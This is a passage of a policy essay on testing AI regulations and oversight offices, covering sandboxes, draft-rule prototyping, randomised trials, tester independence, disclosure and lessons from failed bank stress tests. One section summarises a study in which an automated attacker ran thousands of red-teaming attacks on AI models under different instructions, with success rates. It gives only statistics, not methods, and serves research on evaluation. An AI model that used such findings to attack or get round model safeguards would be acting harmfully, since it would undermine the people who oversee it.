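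None of these outcomes measures the quality of a rule. Funding could have risen just as much if the FCA had let firms test products that later harmed customers. Investors might also value a firm's access to the regulator, which would be more useful if the rules were badly written and hard for others to understand. To judge the rules, researchers would have to compare the losses and complaints of sandbox customers over time with those of people who used similar products outside the sandbox.

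### Who stays away

Sandboxes are weak adversarial tests mainly because firms choose to enter them. Suppose one firm in ten would evade a rule if it could. A random group of 12 firms would have a 72% chance of including at least one evader. If evaders are only a tenth as likely as other firms to apply, the chance falls to 12%. Even an evader that applied would probably comply while officials were watching, just as Volkswagen programmed its cars to meet emissions limits during laboratory tests.

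Officials also have reasons to be lenient. A sandbox that no firm completes successfully looks like a waste of money, and Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Firms may pick the least strict country, as Marcelin warns, and governments that want to attract AI companies may welcome this. Months of close contact with a firm can also lead to regulatory capture, especially if the same officials later decide whether to fine it.

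Still, many failures come from honest confusion. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 companies' AI systems under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not tell for the remaining 40%. A firm that doesn't know how its system is classified can break the law without meaning to. Sandboxes are well suited to finding such problems, because a firm that is safe from fines can admit that it doesn't understand a rule. If eight of 12 participants ask an official the same question, the rule is probably unclear, even if none of them is trying to get round it.

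A tester can treat trouble in a sandbox as strong evidence against a rule, because if cooperative firms can't follow it with an official's help, ordinary firms almost certainly can't. But if all 12 firms manage to follow it, the evidence in its favor is weak, because the tester has learned very little about a firm with something to hide.

### Trying out a draft

Policy prototyping tests a rule before it becomes law. Organisers write a draft rule, or take one from a bill, and ask firms to apply it to their own products as though it were in force. The firms then report which words they couldn't interpret and what compliance would cost.

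The best-known trials come from Open Loop, a programme that Meta runs and funds. In a 2022 exercise, 53 AI companies assessed whether several requirements in the draft AI Act were clear and workable, including those on risk management, data quality and technical documentation. They found much of the text reasonably clear, but objected to a requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any large dataset could meet. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Many others had made the same complaint, so the change can't be credited to Open Loop alone.

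Meta had a direct interest in the outcome, since the Act would regulate its products. The complaint about perfect data is convincing anyway, because anyone who has worked with a large dataset can check it. A finding that a duty costs too much deserves more suspicion, since it depends on the firms' own estimates and on whom the organisers invited. The exercise tested only whether companies could comply, not whether compliance would make the public safer or how a company that didn't want to comply would behave. A legislature could pay for such trials itself and have opponents of the industry help write the questions.

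### Putting the rule on trial

Financial regulators have occasionally tested a rule properly. For decades, American rules restricted short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will drop) while a share's price was falling. In May 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the restriction for about 1,000 of the 3,000 shares in a market index, choosing every third share from a list ranked by trading volume, and kept it for the others. Researchers compared the two groups and found little sign that the restriction prevented manipulation, and the Commission abolished it in July 2007. It introduced a milder version in 2010, after the financial crisis. The trial had taken place in a fairly calm market, so it couldn't show how the restriction would work in a crash, when people most wanted it.

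An AI regulator could do the same with the earlier invented rule that gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Half the firms in a sandbox would start the clock when they confirm an incident, and the other half when they have reasonable grounds to suspect one. With a senior manager's permission, the tester would plant five simulated incidents in each firm's logs over six months and count how many the firm reports to the regulator within 72 hours of the first alert.

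The number of firms matters more than the number of incidents. Suppose there are 40 firms with five incidents each, and those on the first version report 50% of their incidents while those on the second report 70%. If the 200 incidents were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 7 to 33 points. But the same staff handle all the incidents at a firm, so results within a firm will tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.3 within each firm, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 40 points. With only 12 firms, as in Spain, it would run from about −16 to 56, too wide to show which version leads to more reporting. Countries would have to pool their sandboxes to get enough firms, and the Commission's new rules encourage joint ones.

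The regulator should publish its criteria before the first firm enters, because a programme with participants and a budget will always find reasons to continue. For example:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Firms report fewer than half of the planted incidents under both versions | Drop the rule and try another approach, such as inspecting logs |
| One version leads to at least 15 points more reporting, and no more than twice as many false alarms | Adopt that version |
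| Neither of the above | Keep whichever version costs less to follow |
| Someone finds a lawful way round that costs less than complying | Rewrite the rule and repeat the trial, whatever the other results |

The regulator could pay one sandbox participant, such as a small software firm with a good lawyer, to look for loopholes. The firm would enter on the same terms as everyone else and earn a reward for each distinct loophole it found. Only the head of the sandbox would know which firm it was. If the firm added a nominal human reviewer to its product and the supervising officials praised its human oversight, the regulator would learn that the rule has a gap and that its own staff missed it. The firm would need a written plan that lists finding loopholes as an aim, because under the AI Act its protection from fines depends on following the plan and acting in good faith.

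European authorities would struggle to give two firms different versions of the Act, since it applies equally to both. They could instead give each half of the participants different guidance on the same article. An assessor who doesn't know which guidance each firm received could then judge the results. According to the preamble to the new rules, an independent body "may" evaluate the sandboxes. A trial like this should require independent evaluation, because the authority would otherwise be evaluating its own guidance.

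## Running the tests and acting on the results

An authority that tests its own guidance can choose easy cases, and outsiders may never find out. So anyone who wants a test should decide who will run it before choosing what to put in it.

### Who should run the test

More independent testers usually have less access. An agency can start testing its own staff immediately and read all its own files, but its head decides how hard the test is and who sees the result. Academics can publish whatever they find, but they can see only what is public. So when the Cornell students looked for bias audits and found none, they could not tell whether the absence was lawful.

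| Tester | Authority | Access | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Can order its staff to take part | All its own records | Its head can narrow the test or bury the result |
| State auditor | Can demand records from state bodies | Wide, though it may lack AI expertise | The auditor may want headlines |
| Legislature's investigators | Can call officials to hearings, and their employers can change the law | Wide | The majority party may choose a target it dislikes |
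| Academics | None | Public documents and public channels | AI companies may fund their other work |
| Contractor | Whatever the client grants | Whatever the client grants | It wants the client to hire it again |

California's State Auditor seems best suited to test the Office of Emergency Services. It works mostly on requests from a committee of the legislature, can examine agencies' records, and doesn't report to the office it would test. It probably employs few people who understand advanced AI models, so it would need a contractor to write the cases.

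*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes independence rules for a similar case, where a company's board wants outsiders to attack the assumptions behind its AI strategy. Under these rules, an independent committee commissions the work and records its scope, which the executives who own the strategy cannot narrow. Managers may correct factual errors but may not delete or soften a finding, and their reply goes in a separate document. The testers must have no financial interest in what happens next. If someone refuses them access, they report the refusal as a finding.

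That last rule would help most with a public agency. An office that won't show its log of incoming reports may have a good legal reason, but readers should still know that nobody checked the log. Janssen, whose employer, Apparens, published the original working paper, says the scheme has not yet been tried.

### Permission, and keeping bystanders out of it

In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire broke into a county courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test its security and had given them a letter to prove it. The sheriff arrested them anyway, because the building belonged to the county, which hadn't agreed to a test. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and dropped the case four months later.

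A dummy incident report could cause the same trouble. California's 24-hour reports may go to a police force, and the Office of Emergency Services can't consent on the police's behalf. Testers should therefore get written permission from everyone whose staff or systems the test could reach. The permission letter should name the testers, the dates and the kinds of case, and give a phone number that someone will answer at any hour. A lawyer from the Attorney General's office should sign it too.

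A test that looks harmless can hurt people, as researchers at Princeton University learned in 2021. They emailed websites under invented names to ask how each handled requests under privacy laws, and some emails cited a 45-day legal deadline for replying. Many recipients ran small sites that the laws didn't cover. Some feared a lawsuit and consulted lawyers. The university's ethics board had decided beforehand that the study did not count as research on human subjects. The researchers apologised and stopped. Testers of AI laws should check who will open their messages and how taking them seriously might harm those people.

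Officials can also mistake a test for the real thing. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". An employee who believed the threat was real sent a warning to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The mark on a dummy incident report prevents this mistake only if an official who can recognise it is on duty when the report arrives.

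Test calls should not delay real ones on an emergency line. The tester can route them through a spare line to the same operators, make one at a time during a quiet hour, and hang up as soon as the operator has decided where to send the call. A supervisor should be able to end the test if a queue forms.

### When a pass misleads

The best-documented examples of institutional tests that gave false comfort come from banking. A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would be enough for it to survive.

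Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to support the mortgage market, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans in mid-2008. From 2002, their regulator ran a quarterly test that simulated ten bad years. Three prominent economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies passed 24 times in a row. In September 2008 the government took them over, and the rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

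*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the source of most of the losses. The regulator had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The researchers then updated the model each quarter with newer loans, and in another version added variables such as local unemployment.

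| Model | Estimated loss at the takeover, as a share of the loans | When the estimate first passed the legal minimum for capital (0.45%) |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Updated with newer loans | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with extra facts | 3.70% | Second quarter of 2007 |

The original model first signaled a problem in the same quarter as the takeover. The test's housing slump was also too mild. Its house prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to go bad, and then fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in reality. With the real fall in prices, the best model would have shown a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006. But Frame and colleagues point out that almost nobody expected such a fall, and that a test harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than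 it saves.

Even the improved test would have missed most of the build-up, because it covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Officials had deliberately left out future loans because any estimate of them would be speculative. That choice was defensible, but it meant that passing the test was weak evidence of safety for a company that was still buying riskier loans.

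The European Banking Authority had a similar embarrassment with Dexia, a French-Belgian bank. In the test it published in July 2011, Dexia's capital ratio after two imagined bad years was 10.4%, about twice the 5% pass mark. By October, Dexia needed a rescue. Belgium paid €4 billion for its Belgian business, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses, but Dexia had run short of short-term lenders. The scenario also left out a government default, which was what lenders feared.

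Tests of AI oversight could fail in the same ways. Dummy reports written in 2026 will describe the incidents of that year, so testers should write new ones every year based on the latest incidents. An office that handles one report a month perfectly hasn't shown that it could cope with 300 in a week, so testers should state the test conditions alongside the score.

### Whether to publish the test itself

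The US Federal Reserve has been arguing about how much of its stress test banks should see. Since 2020, the results have helped set how much capital each large bank must hold. Banking groups sued in December 2024, complaining that the Fed kept too much of the method secret. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios and invite comments on them. It adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, with results averaged over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

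Bowman (2025), the Fed's head of supervision, argues for openness in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. She says that banks deserve to know how the Fed arrives at a rule that binds them, and that outside criticism should improve the models. There is some evidence for the second point, since two provisions of the final rules came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. The groups that sued also say that anyone can now review the models, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

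Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, cast the dissenting vote. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he compares full publication to handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have been too expensive to keep renewing once a real downturn began. This is good evidence that banks game tests but weaker evidence against publication, because the banks did it while much of the method was still secret, and supervisors eventually caught them.

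Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also expects the comments to push loss estimates down, because a bank will object when a model overstates its losses but not when it understates them. Barr calculated that the proposed loss models would have made banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed replied that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this, but Barr doubts the offset will last.

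Slowness may be the more serious problem. The law required the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to be specific enough for anyone with the data to run it, so the regulator published every equation and had to formally rewrite the rule to change anything. Frame and colleagues think this helps explain why the model never changed, though the two companies also spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and nobody can separate the two effects. The companies could use the published equations to plan ahead. Critics could read them too, but outsiders could not easily check the forecasts because the companies did not release data on individual loans.

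The Fed has already had one such delay. In February 2026 it kept banks' capital buffers at existing levels while it considered the comments, instead of updating them with that year's results. Barr voted against this and, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), called the levels outdated.

Barr would separate the test from capital requirements, so that banks have less to gain by gaming it. This suggests that if a result in AI oversight decides whether an evaluation firm gets a licence, the firm should know the scoring rules and be able to appeal. The tester doesn't need to share scoring rules before sending a dummy report to check whether anyone reads the inbox. In both kinds of test, the tester can publish cases that won't be used again and keep the next ones secret.

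### Steered testers and forewarned guards

The instructions that testers receive can change what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI models and found that the instructions varied widely. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Naming a different type of harm changed the odds of success nearly as much as attacking a different model.

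The attackers were programs, so people might respond differently. Something else in the sets of instructions that included the examples and definitions may also explain part of the gap. But the practical advice holds for institutions too, since a team told to "test the reporting form" will probably never phone the hotline. A tester could give one team a narrow brief and another an open one, then publish both briefs with the results. As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned.

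The people being tested can also make the test easier. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, faced four mock attacks. A computer simulation had predicted that they would lose at least two, but they won all four. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen the attack plans beforehand. Managers noticed the problem only because they had a forecast to compare with the result. Before testing an AI office, a tester should write down the expected result and change some cases on the last day. If the office does much better than expected, the tester should check for leaks.

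### From failures to repairs

Suppose a test of the five-link reporting chain finds that staff notice 80% of events, classify 90% of those correctly, and report 95% of those they classify correctly, and that the agency reads 60% of the reports and acts on 90% of those it reads. The agency then acts on about 37% of all events. The tester can rank the links by how much fixing each one alone would raise that figure.

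| Link | Now | Target | Whole chain after this repair alone | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 60% | 99% | 61% | Agency's chief analyst | 2 weeks |
| Notice | 80% | 90% | 42% | Company's head of monitoring | 3 months |
| Class | 90% | 97% | 40% | Company's incident manager | 6 weeks |
| Act | 90% | 95% | 39% | Agency's deputy director | 1 month |
| Report | 95% | 99% | 38% | Company's lawyer | 1 month |

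Each owner should be one person with the budget to do the work, because no individual is accountable when a working group misses a deadline. Faults in the route for cases of imminent death should go to the top of the list, regardless of their effect on the average.

A count of repairs can mislead. If everyone except the chief analyst finished their repairs, the agency could announce that it had fixed 80% of the failures, even though the chain would detect only 49% of events. Repairing the reading link alone would count as 20% fixed but raise the detection rate to 61%. The progress report should therefore give both the share of failures repaired and the resulting detection rate.

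It also matters who says that a repair works. California's State Auditor asks agencies for progress reports 60 days, six months and a year after an audit, and GAO follows its recommendations for about four years and publishes the share that agencies have carried out. Janssen grades the evidence for a company's assumptions on a six-part scale, which also suits claims about repairs. For an alert that used to reach only one official on leave, it might look like this:

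| Grade | What the agency can show |
|---|---|
| Tested | A surprise dummy report reached the stand-in within an hour |
| Documented | A current duty roster names a stand-in |
| Inferred | The same arrangement works in another department |
| Asserted | A memo says that the problem is solved |
| Contradicted | A real report sat unread last week |
| Unknown | The agency won't release the log |

Only the top grade should count as repaired. The retest needs fresh cases, because staff who remember the old ones can pass without having changed anything. It should also come from someone who didn't design the repair. If analysts read 12 of 20 dummy reports in the first test and 19 of 20 in the second, luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. But they could still be missing as many as 22% of reports, when the target is to read 99%, so the agency should keep sending a few dummy reports every quarter,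 which will also test new staff.

Janssen states that a finding "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality". A sentence like that belongs on the first page of the results, where a press officer can't easily leave it out.

### What to publish, and when

People who find software flaws have spent decades arguing about when to publish them. Most now use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a repair. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025, soon after reporting a flaw privately, it has publicly announced that the flaw exists without giving details.

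Someone testing an institution could adopt the same early notice and deadline. The agency's head would learn of each failure immediately, and the public would learn within a week that a test had taken place. The full results would come out after 90 days, whether or not the agency had fixed the failures, because without a fixed date it could keep asking for more time.

The comparison doesn't hold for faults in a statute. A legislature may need a year or more to amend the law, and it can't debate a repair in secret, so the tester has to publish the type of fault early and hold back only a worked method for exploiting it. Some failures should become public much sooner than 90 days. If a whistleblower hotline loses its messages, an employee may risk their career to leave a report that nobody receives. The agency should close the line or warn callers the same day.

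Embarrassment is a poor reason to delay publishing the results, though officials will often cite security instead. A useful check is whether the information would let an adversary do anything they couldn't do already. A dishonest company could learn something from the number of reports that went unread last year, but the legislature would learn much more.

### Whether a failed test will sink the institution

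Officials who refuse to be tested often fear that opponents will use a failure to close their institution, and that fear has some basis. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 96%. The screening agency retrained its staff, but ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in another round of tests in 2017. In March 2025, two senators introduced a bill to abolish the agency and hand its work to private companies. One of the senators, Mike Lee, cited the agency's repeated failures in such tests.

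State AI offices have opponents too. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If a test showed that California's office had left serious reports unread, someone would surely cite it as proof that the state should stop trying to regulate AI.

The opponents could be right in some cases. A weak overseer can do more harm than none if people rely on it, as investors relied on the tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Replacing an institution can also repair it. Congress abolished the two companies' regulator in July 2008 and created a new one with wider powers, though too late to prevent the takeover. But a low score alone isn't enough reason to abolish an institution. An office that catches 37% of incidents catches more than no office, so a critic has to show that something else would catch more for the same money.

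The first big American bank test, in 2009, offers a better model for handling failure. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, recounts that ten of the 19 banks came up short by $75 billion in total. They had six months to raise the money. Nine raised it from private investors, and public funds were available to any that couldn't. Investors believed the results partly because, with those funds available, the government could safely publish bad ones.

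A legislature could do the same for an AI office by setting aside money for repairs before the test begins. It could also decide in advance what would justify closure, such as the office failing two retests on the same link after receiving the staff it asked for. The office would then have less reason to resist the test, and its opponents would have to wait for the retests before they could justify closing it.
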